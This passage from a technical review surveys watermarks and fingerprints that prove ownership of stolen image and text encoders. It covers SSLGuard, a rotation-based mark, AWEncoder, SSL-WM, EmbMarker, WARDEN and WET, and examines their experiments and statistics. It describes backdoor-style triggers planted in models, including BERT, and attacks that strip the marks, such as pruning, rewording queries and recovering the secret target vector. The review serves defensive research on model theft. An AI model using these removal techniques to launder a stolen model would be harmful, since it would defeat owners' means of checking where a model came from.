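A thief who has the marked encoder can try to damage the watermark directly. The watermark rate stayed at 1.00 when noise was added to the input images and above 0.5 when it was added to the embeddings. Cutting every number in the embedding down to a whole number erased the watermark on the MoCo v2 encoder, but accuracy on STL-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

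Cong and colleagues also embedded a second SSLGuard mark over the first. The watermark rate was still 1.00 with the original key, and it was between 0.98 and 1.00 with the new one. The owner can still recognise the encoder after this attack, but the thief also has a working key, so the watermark rate can't show which of them marked it first.

Pruning usually did little harm to the watermark. In the worst case, deleting 40% of the BYOL encoder's weights lowered the watermark rate to 0.50. Cong and colleagues take this as support for their threshold, but their rule requires a rate above 0.5, so applied strictly it would miss this copy. They do suggest a lower threshold, since every clean encoder scored zero. That would catch the pruned copy but would rely more heavily on a small sample of clean encoders.

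Cong and colleagues report that SSLGuard withstands fine-tuning, but their test differed from the full fine-tuning a thief would do for a new product. They took a pruned encoder and retrained all its weights to reproduce the embeddings of the marked encoder. On one pruned BYOL encoder, this raised accuracy on STL-10 from 91.7% to 95.4%, and the watermark rate rose as accuracy recovered. This is to be expected, because training on the marked encoder's embeddings pulls the copy back towards it. A camera firm that fine-tunes on traffic signs uses the signs' labels as targets, and nothing in those labels would restore the mark. The experiment shows that a damaged copy can recover the watermark from its source, but not whether the watermark survives transfer to a new task.

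SSLGuard's watermark also can't be read when the encoder sits behind a downstream classifier, because the decoder needs an embedding. In a later test by Jiang and colleagues, a backdoor detector flagged all 64 SSLGuard encoders.

### A private task: which way up is the picture?

Dziedzic and colleagues did not use a trigger. They doubted that a trigger in the input would be tied closely enough to the rest of the encoder for a thief to copy it by accident. They looked for a mark that would show up in the embedding of every picture, so that the answers to ordinary queries would carry it.

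SimCLR trains an encoder to ignore cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring. Dziedzic and colleagues also trained the encoder to retain information about rotation, which is not one of those changes. They made two views of each training picture, one rotated by an angle between 0° and 180° and the other by an angle between 180° and 360°. A small two-layer network, the augmentation predictor, had to tell from a view's embedding which range its angle came from. They trained the encoder on this task together with the usual contrastive loss.

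The predictor is the owner's key. To test a suspect encoder, the owner rotates a set of training pictures, collects the suspect's embeddings, and counts how often the predictor picks the right half. An unrelated encoder should score about 50%, and a separately trained one did. A copy should score higher, because imitating the embeddings also reproduces the rotation information in them.

Copies scored higher, though not by much. Those made with 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries got between 59% and 64% right, whether the thief sent the pictures unaltered or with SimCLR's standard alterations. Those made with the same number of queries from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, got 57% to 59%. But if the thief rotated the pictures while copying, the score reached 78.5% with one of the three losses tested.

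An accuracy seven or eight points above chance can't be detected from a single picture but can be from many. The standard error of a guesser's score on $N$ pictures is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. For 1,000 pictures that is 1.6 points, so 57% would be more than four standard errors above chance. Dziedzic and colleagues used a t-test, which compares an average difference with its expected random variation. For a copy made with 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the difference from the unrelated model was 0.07 and the p-value was about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. With 50,000 queries, the difference was 0.11 and the p-value about $10^{-21}$.

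These p-values rule out lucky guessing by the predictor. They give little information about how much honestly trained encoders differ from one another, because that would take scores from many independently trained encoders. The method also depends on what Dziedzic and colleagues call two "heavy assumptions". One is that honestly trained encoders would not contain this particular information. But an honest developer might have trained an encoder to predict rotation, a known self-supervised method that the paper mentions in its background section. The owner's predictor might still fail on that developer's embeddings, since two networks trained separately arrange their features differently, but the experiments did not cover this case.

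The other assumption is that the thief can't guess the private task and easily remove its traces. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that removal would take about as much effort as training from scratch, but leave a full test to future work. Jiang and colleagues later ran a simpler test while comparing the method with their own scheme. On a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the rotation mark was at first as clear as theirs, with a p-value near $10^{-25}$. Fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 pictures, or pruning 70% of the weights, raised the p-value to 1.00, so the mark was no longer detectable. Neither attack required guessing the task. Embedding the rotation mark also lowered accuracy by 14.89 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to ignore changes to a picture, and the mark, which requires it to detect one.

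### Other defences, and the same group's change of course

Dziedzic and colleagues examined five defences against extraction, including the rotation mark, and thought none was ready for encoders. They also tried adding random noise to the embeddings that a service returns. Noise with a mean of 10 cut a thief's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.3% to 56.9%, but a paying customer's only from 67.1% to 65.7%. Noise with a mean of zero hurt both about equally. The first result looks fragile, because noise with a mean of 10 mostly shifts every number by the same amount, and a thief who suspected this could probably subtract it. A more refined defence would choose noise that misleads the thief's training but not the customer's, but the service would have to simulate both a thief's network and a customer's classifier without knowing the customer's task.

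Spotting thieves by their queries is no easier. An encoder is meant to accept any kind of picture, so there is no normal pattern of use to compare against. Dziedzic and colleagues could detect customers who sent two altered versions of the same picture, as some extraction methods require, but a threshold that wrongly matched 12.3% of unrelated queries still missed 35.1% of the real pairs. Their best attack needs no altered versions, so this check would not catch it. Making customers solve a computational puzzle before each answer has the same problem, because the service would have to judge which queries are suspicious to set the puzzle's difficulty.

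They also tried dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspect model has learned from the owner's private training data. Versions for classifiers measure how far the training examples lie from the boundaries between classes. An encoder has no such boundaries, so they compared the contrastive loss on private and public pictures, and found a much weaker signal than in classifiers. In May 2022 they concluded that methods for recognising a stolen encoder after the theft, including watermarking, were the most promising.

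By September the group was less keen on watermarks. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had repeatedly removed watermarks without much loss of accuracy, and that an owner has to embed a watermark during training, so marking an existing encoder means retraining it. The second objection fits their own rotation mark better than SSLGuard, which they also cite, because Cong and colleagues used SSLGuard to mark already trained encoders in 11 to 18 hours on one graphics processor.

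They went back to dataset inference with a more sensitive test. An arbitrator splits the owner's private training data into two parts, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and fits a statistical model $\mathcal{E}$ to the suspect's embeddings of $P_2$. The model gives each new embedding a log-likelihood, a number that is higher the more typical the embedding is. The arbitrator then averages this over $P_1$ and over a set $N$ of similar pictures that the owner never used in training:

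$$u_P = \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{x \in P_1} \mathcal{E}(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathcal{E}(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the suspect encoder. Encoders slightly overfit their training data, and copies inherit some of this overfitting. If $u_P$ is significantly higher than $u_N$, the arbitrator concludes that the suspect derives from the owner's encoder or its data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

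This is a fingerprint, so it leaves the encoder and its accuracy unchanged. It also works when a thief disguises the embeddings by shuffling or mixing their numbers, because the arbitrator fits a new model to whatever the suspect returns. An SSLGuard decoder takes its 2,048 inputs in a fixed order, and Cong and colleagues did not test shuffling as an attack. However, Jiang and colleagues cite later evidence that the fingerprint test often wrongly identifies encoders trained independently on similar data as stolen. The arbitrator also needs the owner's private training data and direct access to the suspect encoder, so an owner who can only send pictures to a sign reader and see its answers cannot use the test.

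## 2022 to 2024: watermarks read through a downstream classifier the owner has never seen

SSLGuard's decoder and the rotation predictor both take embeddings as input, but the firm with the sign reader doesn't return embeddings. Let $e$ be the stolen encoder and $c$ the classifier the firm trained on top of it. If the owner sends a picture $x$, they get back only the label $c(e(x))$.

The firm chose the labels, so the owner can't test for a particular one and can only check whether the classifier's answers agree. Two methods from 2022 send the same picture with and without the trigger and check whether the answer changes. SSL-WM sends many different pictures that all carry the trigger and checks whether they get the same answer.

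### A trigger that changes the answer

Wu, Qiu and colleagues took the first approach in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning* (2022). They train a marked version $f'$ of a finished encoder $f$, so that a trigger $t$ moves a picture's embedding away from where it would normally lie. In the notation used above for BadEncoder, the two losses amount to

$$L_{\text{keep}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{push}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus t), f(x \oplus t)\big)$$

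$L_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the marked encoder's embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the clean encoder's. $L_{\text{push}}$ falls as the two encoders' embeddings of the same triggered picture move further apart. Unlike BadEncoder, the method uses no reference image, so the owner doesn't have to guess the thief's task.

A ResNet ends by averaging numbers that cannot be negative, so the cosine similarity of two of its embeddings lies between 0 and 1. If $L_{\text{push}}$ reaches 0, the triggered picture's embedding is nonzero only in features that the clean encoder sets to zero. A sign classifier then scores the picture on features that have little to do with the sign in it, and will give its original answer only by chance.

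Lv and colleagues tested the mark on a ResNet-18 encoder and found that downstream classifiers mislabeled 89.01% of triggered pictures on average. That may be close to the highest possible rate. According to Jiang and colleagues, the trigger tends to make the classifier put all pictures in one class. If it did so in a ten-class task, a tenth of a balanced test set would already belong to that class, so at most 90% of the labels could be wrong.

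Jiang and colleagues object that the test depends on how well the classifier handles the owner's test pictures. One unmarked classifier in Lv and colleagues' experiments, built on OpenAI's CLIP encoder, read only 29.83% of German traffic signs correctly. It was wrong about 70% of the time without any trigger, so a high error rate on triggered signs would prove little. Pictures from the wrong domain can hide an intact mark, because a traffic-sign classifier may call a dog "stop" with or without the trigger. The mark is also easy to forge, because a thief can search for another pattern that makes the classifier make mistakes just as often.

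### AWEncoder: a trigger that the marked model ignores

*AWEncoder* (2022) keeps the comparison with and without the trigger but reverses the expected result. The owner first looks for a faint perturbation $w$ that already disrupts the unmarked encoder $E$. A single key image $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as a photograph of a plane, serves as the target, and the search lowers

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x + w),\, E(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\big]$$

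This step changes only $w$ and leaves the encoder's weights fixed. Limiting the size of $w$ keeps the altered pictures looking normal. Afterwards, adding $w$ to almost any picture moves its embedding close to that of the plane.

The owner then trains the encoder to resist this perturbation. The total loss is the ordinary contrastive loss plus 40 times a watermark loss:

$$L_{\text{wat}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(E(x)),\, \sigma(E(x+w))\big)\big]$$

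Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function, which turns the embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one such list is from another. The loss is zero when a picture has the same embedding with and without $w$. Training therefore gives the owner an encoder whose embeddings hardly change under the perturbation $w$, unlike those of the unmarked version.

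To test a suspect classifier, the owner sends 1,000 pictures related to its task, each with and without $w$, and computes a score, the share of labels that stay the same. A high score indicates the mark. The journal version, *AWEncoder* (2023), states in one sentence both that the score should be as high as possible and that verification succeeds when it is below the threshold. The second statement is probably a slip. In experiments on three downstream tasks, the score separated marked models from clean ones more clearly than the test of Wu and colleagues did.

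However, the clean models in this comparison contained the owner's encoder before marking, which was also the encoder used in the search for $w$. In a false accusation, the suspect's encoder would have been trained by somebody else. If $w$ happens not to disturb that encoder much, few labels will change and an innocent model will look marked. An encoder trained to resist small perturbations in general would carry the same risk. The experiments did include perturbations made with a different key image, at a different strength or from a ResNet-50, and all of these scored much worse on the marked model than the right one. That makes it hard for a cheat to pass with the wrong key, but it doesn't show how an independent encoder responds to the right one.

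Fine-tuning and pruning weakened both marks when read through a classifier, but *AWEncoder* held up better than the mark of Wu and colleagues. A copy that loses Wu's mark stops reacting to the trigger, while one that loses the effect of *AWEncoder*'s training starts reacting to it again.

### SSL-WM: one place for every triggered input

Lv and colleagues developed SSL-WM, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024, around agreement between different pictures. They train the encoder to give every input with the trigger nearly the same embedding. Write $e$ for the encoder, $wm$ for the trigger, $s$ for cosine similarity and $D_s$ for the shadow data, a collection of pictures set aside for embedding the mark. The loss is

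$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \lambda_1 L_{wm}, \qquad L_{wm} = -\sum_{\substack{x_i, x_j \in D_s \\ i \neq j}} s\big(e(x_i \oplus wm),\, e(x_j \oplus wm)\big)$$

$L_{\text{utility}}$ is the self-supervised loss the encoder already uses, and $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of the watermark. The method can therefore be added to contrastive or generative training without redesigning either.

Some algebra shows what $L_{wm}$ rewards. Scale each triggered embedding to length 1 and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Then

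$$\sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j = \Big\lVert \sum_{i} u_i \Big\rVert^2 - n$$

The right-hand side is largest when all the vectors point the same way and their sum has length $n$. $L_{wm}$ has no denominator like SimCLR's to prevent this, so the encoder collapses on triggered inputs. It keeps its ordinary behaviour on other inputs because $L_{wm}$ applies only to triggered ones.

Nothing in the loss says where the shared direction should be, and the owner doesn't need to choose one. Suppose the thief's last layer has one row of weights $v_k$ per class, as in the sign reader above. Let the triggered embeddings all lie within a distance $\delta$ of some point $p$, and let the classifier label $p$ as class $a$. For any rival class $b$ and any triggered embedding $h$,

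$$(v_a - v_b) \cdot h \;\geq\; (v_a - v_b) \cdot p \;-\; \lVert v_a - v_b \rVert\, \delta$$

If class $a$ leads every other class at $p$ by more than the last term, every triggered input gets label $a$. A tighter cluster requires a smaller lead. The thief's choice of classifier determines which label $a$ is, but hardly affects whether the triggered inputs get the same label.

The argument has two gaps. First, cosine similarity controls only the direction of an embedding, not its length. Length does not change the answer of a plain linear layer, because doubling $h$ doubles every score, but it can change the answer of a classifier with a hidden layer or constant terms. Second, the point $p$ may lie near a boundary between two classes, in which case the answers will split between them. A two-way split would still stand out among 43 signs, but with only two labels it would look like ordinary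 behaviour.

### Shadow data from several domains

An encoder trained with the trigger only on photographs of animals might map triggered animals to a single point but leave triggered road signs scattered. The owner would also like to test a road-sign classifier with pictures of signs, because the firm running it could reject photographs of animals as irrelevant. The trigger therefore has to produce a cluster even on kinds of images that the owner never used for marking.

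Lv and colleagues borrowed a solution from domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on unfamiliar kinds of data. If a feature stays the same across several kinds of data, it will probably stay the same on a new kind. They collected 8,000 shadow images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, and added the trigger to all of them. For language, they inserted the string "bbb" into text from Wikipedia, film reviews and two sets of sentence pairs.

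The four image collections were also among the downstream tasks or close to them, so the researchers left a collection out of the shadow data when they tested on it, as Lv and colleagues also note in their conference slides. The watermark read through a sign classifier was therefore embedded without any sign images. The fourth image task, CINIC-10, was not a candidate for the shadow data, but it combines pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which were. A good result on it is therefore weak evidence that the watermark works in unfamiliar domains.

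### Measuring agreement in bits

Lv and colleagues measure how varied a suspect classifier's predictions are on triggered inputs, and test whether that is unusual compared with its predictions on clean inputs. Counting how many triggered inputs get the most common label would require a different threshold for each task, because 10% agreement is what chance would give with ten classes but is far above chance with 1,000.

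For the clean inputs they draw 30 samples from every class of the downstream task, which makes 300 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 1,290 for the 43 signs. They do this several times to get sets $D_{c1}, \dots, D_{cn}$, and make one triggered set by adding the trigger to clean samples. For each set they record the share $y_i$ of answers that fall in class $i$ and compute the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

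where $M$ is the number of classes. Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 M$, when the answers are spread evenly. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which a marked model would score below zero.)

Let $H_{wm}$ be the entropy of the triggered set and $H_{\text{all}}$ the list of all the entropies, clean and triggered. The outlier index is

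$$\text{index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H_{\text{all}}) - H_{wm}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\big(\lvert H_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{median}(H_{\text{all}}) \rvert\big)$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a measure of spread that a single extreme value barely affects. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.4826 times the MAD, so the index measures how many standard deviations, estimated from the MAD, a value lies below the median. Lv and colleagues classify a suspect as a copy when the index exceeds 3, because 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

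Take a ten-class task. Perfectly even answers have an entropy of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. A real classifier makes some mistakes, so suppose six clean sets give 3.29, 3.30, 3.31, 3.31, 3.32 and 3.32 bits. Now suppose that 85% of triggered inputs get one label and the other 15% are spread evenly over the remaining nine:

$$H_{wm} = 0.85 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.85} + 0.15 \log_2 \frac{9}{0.15} = 0.20 + 0.89 = 1.09 \text{ bits}$$

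The median of all seven numbers is 3.31. Their distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 2.22, so the MAD is 0.01. The index is $2.22 / (1.4826 \times 0.01)$, or about 150.

The large result comes mainly from the denominator. The clean sets differ from one another by a few hundredths of a bit, so a gap of two bits is enormous by comparison. The index for the same task at two levels of clean spread is:

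| Triggered inputs that get the most common label | Entropy in bits | Index if MAD is 0.01 | Index if MAD is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.09 | 150 | 30 |
| 60% | 2.24 | 72 | 14 |
| 30% | 3.10 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 3.30 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When the clean answers are consistent, the test can detect a mark that has lost most of its strength, but a trivial difference can also push an innocent model over the threshold. An index of 150 isn't five times as much evidence as an index of 30, since the triggered answers may be identical in the two cases. If a classifier made no mistakes, every clean set would have the same entropy, the MAD would be zero and the index would be undefined.

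The test needs only the top label for each query, so hiding the class probabilities doesn't block it. Lv and colleagues advise owners to mix triggered inputs sparingly with clean ones, possibly from several accounts, because a firm that logged its embeddings might notice several nearly identical ones in a row.

### Results on 22 combinations of encoder and task

Lv and colleagues marked six encoders. Four were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, three by contrastive methods and one by BiGAN, which trains an encoder together with an image generator. The other two were released models, CLIP and the language model BERT, which they trained further to add the mark. For images they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier. The outlier indices were:

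| Marked encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Traffic signs | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 99.45 | 22.24 | 53.43 | 37.47 |
| MoCo v2 | 27.97 | 99.45 | 53.97 | 27.26 |
| BYOL | 17.49 | 3.67 | 32.54 | 9.51 |
| CLIP | 4.22 | 57.07 | 5.94 | not tested |
| BiGAN | 3.74 | 13.66 | 27.09 | 6.02 |

BERT's index was 16.18 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 63.42 for spotting paraphrases and 55.27 for rating film reviews. For these tasks the researchers fine-tuned BERT together with the classifier, as is usual in language work. All 22 indices were above 3, with an average of 33.50, while the highest among their 22 clean counterparts was 1.22.

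Three of the four ResNet-18 encoders scored higher on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, although signs were meant to be the hardest image task because they share neither categories nor style with the encoders' training data. The number of classes probably explains part of this. Predictions spread evenly over 43 signs have an entropy of 5.43 bits, so a collapse to one label can open a gap of more than five bits. The largest possible gap is 3.32 bits for ten classes and one bit for two. BERT reached an index of 63.42 on paraphrases, a two-label task. With a gap of at most one bit, that index requires a MAD of 0.011 bits or less, so the clean sets must have varied very little.

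The success rate was 100%, but four of the indices were below 6, so some margins were narrow. BYOL on STL-10 scored 3.67, and a plot of the BYOL embeddings on CIFAR-10 shows a few triggered pictures next to ordinary ones instead of in the cluster. The low scores of CLIP and BiGAN mostly occurred with inaccurate classifiers. CLIP's sign classifier was 26.50% accurate and BiGAN's CIFAR-10 classifier 51.27%, and an inaccurate classifier's predictions on clean pictures are likely to be uneven and to vary more between sets.

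Jiang and colleagues later tested SSL-WM while preparing a rival scheme. On every downstream task, more than 85% of triggered inputs got the same label with a marked encoder, compared with 10% to 15% for the most common label with a clean encoder. Their marked models had indices of 17.56 to 31.43, which confirms the main result, but clean models scored as high as 4.53, above the threshold.

### Full fine-tuning, pruning and noise

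Frozen transfer leaves the triggered embeddings exactly where the owner put them. Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of two marked encoders together with the new classifier:

| Encoder and task | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Index, frozen | Index, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 83.81% | 85.19% | 99.45 | 34.05 |
| SimCLR, STL-10 | 71.29% | 76.00% | 22.24 | 44.76 |
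| SimCLR, traffic signs | 64.29% | 97.99% | 53.43 | 480.54 |
| SimCLR, CINIC-10 | 70.34% | 75.09% | 37.47 | 45.85 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 70.20% | 86.00% | 4.22 | 31.86 |
| CLIP, STL-10 | 92.60% | 81.79% | 57.07 | 21.51 |
| CLIP, traffic signs | 26.50% | 93.13% | 5.94 | 100.71 |

This is much better than the results for classifier watermarks. After transfer to a new task, as few as 24% of Adi's secret pictures kept their labels. SSL-WM has a weaker requirement, since triggered inputs can share any label, and fine-tuning on traffic signs puts little pressure on the encoder to separate them.

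The rise in most of the indices does not show that fine-tuning strengthened the mark. In six of the seven rows, the index moved in the same direction as the accuracy. A classifier that gets 98% of signs right gives almost perfectly even answers to every clean set, so the MAD shrinks and the index grows even if the cluster is no tighter than before. An index of 480.54 requires a MAD below 0.008 bits.

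In a separate experiment, Lv and colleagues assumed the thief had some of the owner's test data. They used 30% of each task's test samples to further fine-tune the finished classifier, including its encoder, at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001. Accuracy was less steady at the higher rate, but the index stayed well above 3. Both rates are low. Jiang and colleagues used 0.001 when they attacked their own mark, and the higher rates did most of the damage to marks on classifiers.

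Lv and colleagues pruned the SimCLR and BERT classifiers by setting the smallest weights to zero, in steps from 10% to 90%. Both the accuracy and the mark survived when less than 30% of the weights were removed. At 90%, the index on the image tasks fell below 3, but accuracy had dropped to between 11.9% and 22.3%. Lv and colleagues suggest that triggered and ordinary inputs activate similar neurons, so pruning can't damage one without the other. The index may also have fallen because a nearly ruined classifier tends to give a few labels to everything, which lowers the entropy of its clean answers too, so the triggered set no longer stands out. BERT lost accuracy sooner. With half its weights removed, it scored below 60% on the two-label tasks, close to guessing, while the index on such badly pruned two-label models could still average 6.06.

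A thief might instead add random noise to every incoming picture. With noise that lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points, the indices for the four SimCLR classifiers ranged from 22.97 to 167.50. The highest, for CIFAR-10, is well above the 99.45 measured without noise, another sign that differences between large indices mean little. Adding noise to the class probabilities hurt the thief more than the owner. Changing enough top labels took so much noise that accuracy fell to 46.22% on CIFAR-10 and 13.74% on traffic signs, and the indices were still between 7.81 and 26.18.

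### SSLGuard behind a classifier

Lv and colleagues also watermarked ResNet-18 encoders with SSLGuard's published code, built downstream classifiers on them and applied their own entropy test. SSLGuard had no test for this situation.

| Downstream task | SSLGuard's index | SSL-WM's index |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.675 | 88.95 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.674 | 47.06 |
| Traffic signs | 0.305 | 68.01 |
| STL-10 | 3.512 | 50.17 |

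The owner of an SSLGuard encoder would have missed the theft on three of the four tasks. On STL-10, the index just passed the threshold. SSLGuard trains a decoder to find the secret vector in triggered embeddings, and the decoder can find it even when a classifier trained for another task gives those embeddings different labels.

The comparison may understate how detectable SSLGuard's watermark is, though. The trigger covered 1.56% of each picture, whereas Cong and colleagues designed SSLGuard around one that covers 35%. Jiang and colleagues later measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between triggered embeddings for both SSLGuard and SSL-WM. Almost any classifier would normally give embeddings that similar the same label, and the entropy test should then have detected them. The difference in trigger size could explain the disagreement, but neither group tested that.

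### What the owner has to bring, and the theft left untested

The entropy test assumes that the owner knows the suspect's task and has examples of it, drawn evenly from every class. This is easy for road signs, which anyone can photograph. It would be much harder if the suspect were a firm that sorts its own factory parts into 60 internal categories, because the owner would have to guess the categories from the classifier's answers and collect 30 pictures of each. Uneven samples would lower the entropy of the clean sets and narrow the gap that the test relies on. AWEncoder's test similarly needs 1,000 pictures related to the task, but they don't have to be spread evenly across classes because the test compares each picture only with itself.

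All of the image tasks were also classification tasks. The entropy test has no direct equivalent for a stolen encoder in a product that outlines objects or writes captions, because such a product doesn't output one label from a fixed list.

Lv and colleagues left model extraction to future work, and they doubt that anyone can copy an encoder well through a downstream classifier. But an owner who sells embeddings by the query is directly exposed to extraction, and SSL-WM was not designed to withstand it. SSL-WM does not simulate extraction, a step that SSLGuard's watermark needed to survive in extracted copies. SSL-WM is promising for an owner whose weights leak, but there is little reason to expect its watermark to appear in a copy made from purchased embeddings.

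## 2023 to 2026: marking the embeddings a paid service returns

From 2023, several research groups put the watermark in the embeddings a company sells by the query instead of in the encoder's weights. The company leaves its model unchanged and alters some of the embeddings before returning them, so a copy trained on them also learns the alterations. SSLGuard, by Cong and colleagues, protects against the same theft but requires retraining the encoder, whereas this approach requires only some arithmetic on each embedding returned.

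The company can't tell a thief from a customer, so it also sends the altered embeddings to paying customers, a drawback that a fingerprint would avoid. The company alters the embeddings after the encoder produces them, so anyone who steals the encoder's weights gets an unmarked model.

Most of this work is on text, and the main experiments share a set-up. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which returns 1,536 numbers for each text, stands in for the company's service. The thief trains a copy, usually built on BERT, to reproduce the service's embeddings. The texts come from four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative), MIND (news in 18 categories), AG News (news in four categories) and Enron (emails, spam or not). Researchers train a small classifier on the altered embeddings to measure how much quality customers lose.

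### EmbMarker: trigger words and a target vector

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first of these schemes, EmbMarker. The company picks 20 trigger words at random from words of moderate frequency, between 0.5% and 1% in a large text collection. Very common triggers would alter too many embeddings, harming customers and making the mark easy to notice, while very rare ones might never appear in the thief's queries.

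The company also chooses a secret target vector $w$. Let $v$ be the true embedding of a text, scaled to length 1 like $w$, and let $k$ be the number of different trigger words in the text. The service returns

$$v' = \frac{(1-q)\,v + q\,w}{\lVert (1-q)\,v + q\,w \rVert}, \qquad q = \frac{\min(k, 4)}{4}$$

A text without trigger words gets its true embedding. Each trigger word raises the target embedding's share of the returned embedding by a quarter, so a text with four or more gets the target embedding.

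To see what this does to a customer, suppose the target is at right angles to the true embedding. The cosine similarity between the returned and true embeddings is then

$$\cos(v', v) = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + q^2}}$$

| Trigger words in the text | Target's weight $q$ | Cosine with the true embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 0.00 |

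Two trigger words do far more damage than one, but most of the altered texts in the experiments had only one. Classifier accuracy fell by at most 0.21 percentage points.

To test a suspect service, the company sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words. It computes the cosine similarity between each returned embedding and $w$, then subtracts the ordinary texts' average from the trigger texts' average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also compares the two sets of cosines, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues call the suspect a copy when the p-value is below 0.005.

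The difference in average cosine was between 0.04 and 0.13 for copies trained on marked embeddings, with p-values below $10^{-5}$ on all four datasets. For copies trained on unmarked embeddings, the difference stayed within 0.01 of zero. A rival scheme that relied on one rare trigger never got a p-value below 0.09, probably because the thief's texts seldom contained the trigger.

The company's own service would return exactly $w$ for a text with four trigger words, whereas the copy's embedding shifts only slightly towards $w$. This shift is detectable even when the thief's data contain no text with four triggers, so the copy must be adding up what it learned from texts with fewer.

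The test as described compares the suspect's embeddings with the company's own target vector, so it fails if the thief has reordered the numbers in each embedding. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed using the embedding of a secret text as the target. The company asks the suspect service to embed that text and compares the result with the service's other embeddings. The thief has reordered all of them in the same way, so the comparison still works. Several later schemes adopted this fix.

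### More targets, then a secret matrix

EmbMarker adds the same vector to every altered embedding, so an attacker who works out that vector can subtract it. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with an attack called CSE, which recovered the vector almost exactly, with a cosine above 0.99. Copies made after the attack had a difference in cosine of at most 0.01 and p-values of 0.04 or more, so the company would not have recognised them. Classifier accuracy dropped by 0.7 to 2.7 points on three datasets and rose by about one point on Enron.

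WARDEN, their replacement, splits the trigger words into $R$ groups and gives each group its own target:

$$v' \propto \Big(1 - \sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r\Big)\,v + \sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r\,w_r$$

Here $q_r$ is the weight due to trigger words from group $r$. The total number of trigger words stays the same, so the share of altered texts also stays the same. CSE became less effective as the number of targets grew.

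The company runs a separate test for each target and declares a copy if any of them is positive. With one test at a p-value threshold of 0.05, an innocent service has a 5% chance of being declared a copy. With four independent tests the chance is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, and with ten it is 40%. Shetty and colleagues found that with many targets the p-value could wrongly mark an unmarked model as a copy, while the differences in cosine remained reliable. They advise companies to run a preliminary study before choosing $R$.

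WARDEN still depends on particular words, and a thief can reword texts before sending them. *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) reports that rewording weakened the mark on three of the four datasets. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a marked example scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On Enron the AUC fell from 97.4% to between 67.5% and 72.0%, and classifiers lost one to three points of accuracy. On AG News the AUC stayed at 100%. AG News texts are more than three times as long as those in any other dataset, so a reworded version may gain new trigger words as well as lose old ones.

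WET drops the trigger words and alters every embedding. The company multiplies each one by a secret matrix $T$ and scales the result to length 1:

$$v' = \frac{T v}{\lVert T v \rVert}$$

Each row of $T$ contains 25 random weights and is otherwise zero. Every row is the row above shifted one place along, which usually makes the matrix invertible. To test a suspect, the company applies the inverse of $T$ to its embeddings and checks whether the results match the true ones. Mixing the embeddings of several texts doesn't remove the mark, because

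$$T\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Ta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Tb$$

so a mixture of marked embeddings is a marked mixture.

The AUC was 100% on every dataset, with and without rewording, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of WARDEN's. After the inverse was applied, cosine similarity to the true embeddings was 0.86 to 0.89 higher for a copy's embeddings than for embeddings marked with a different matrix. This shows that the wrong key fails, but gives little information about how an independently built service would score. Shetty and colleagues also concede that an attacker who recovers a single row of $T$ has the whole matrix.

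WET also lacks the protection that Peng and colleagues had added to EmbMarker. The inverse of $T$ works only if the numbers are in their original order, so shifting their positions defeats the test. In two later comparisons, the test's p-value was above 0.05 on all four datasets after such a shift.

### Marks that ignore the meaning of a text

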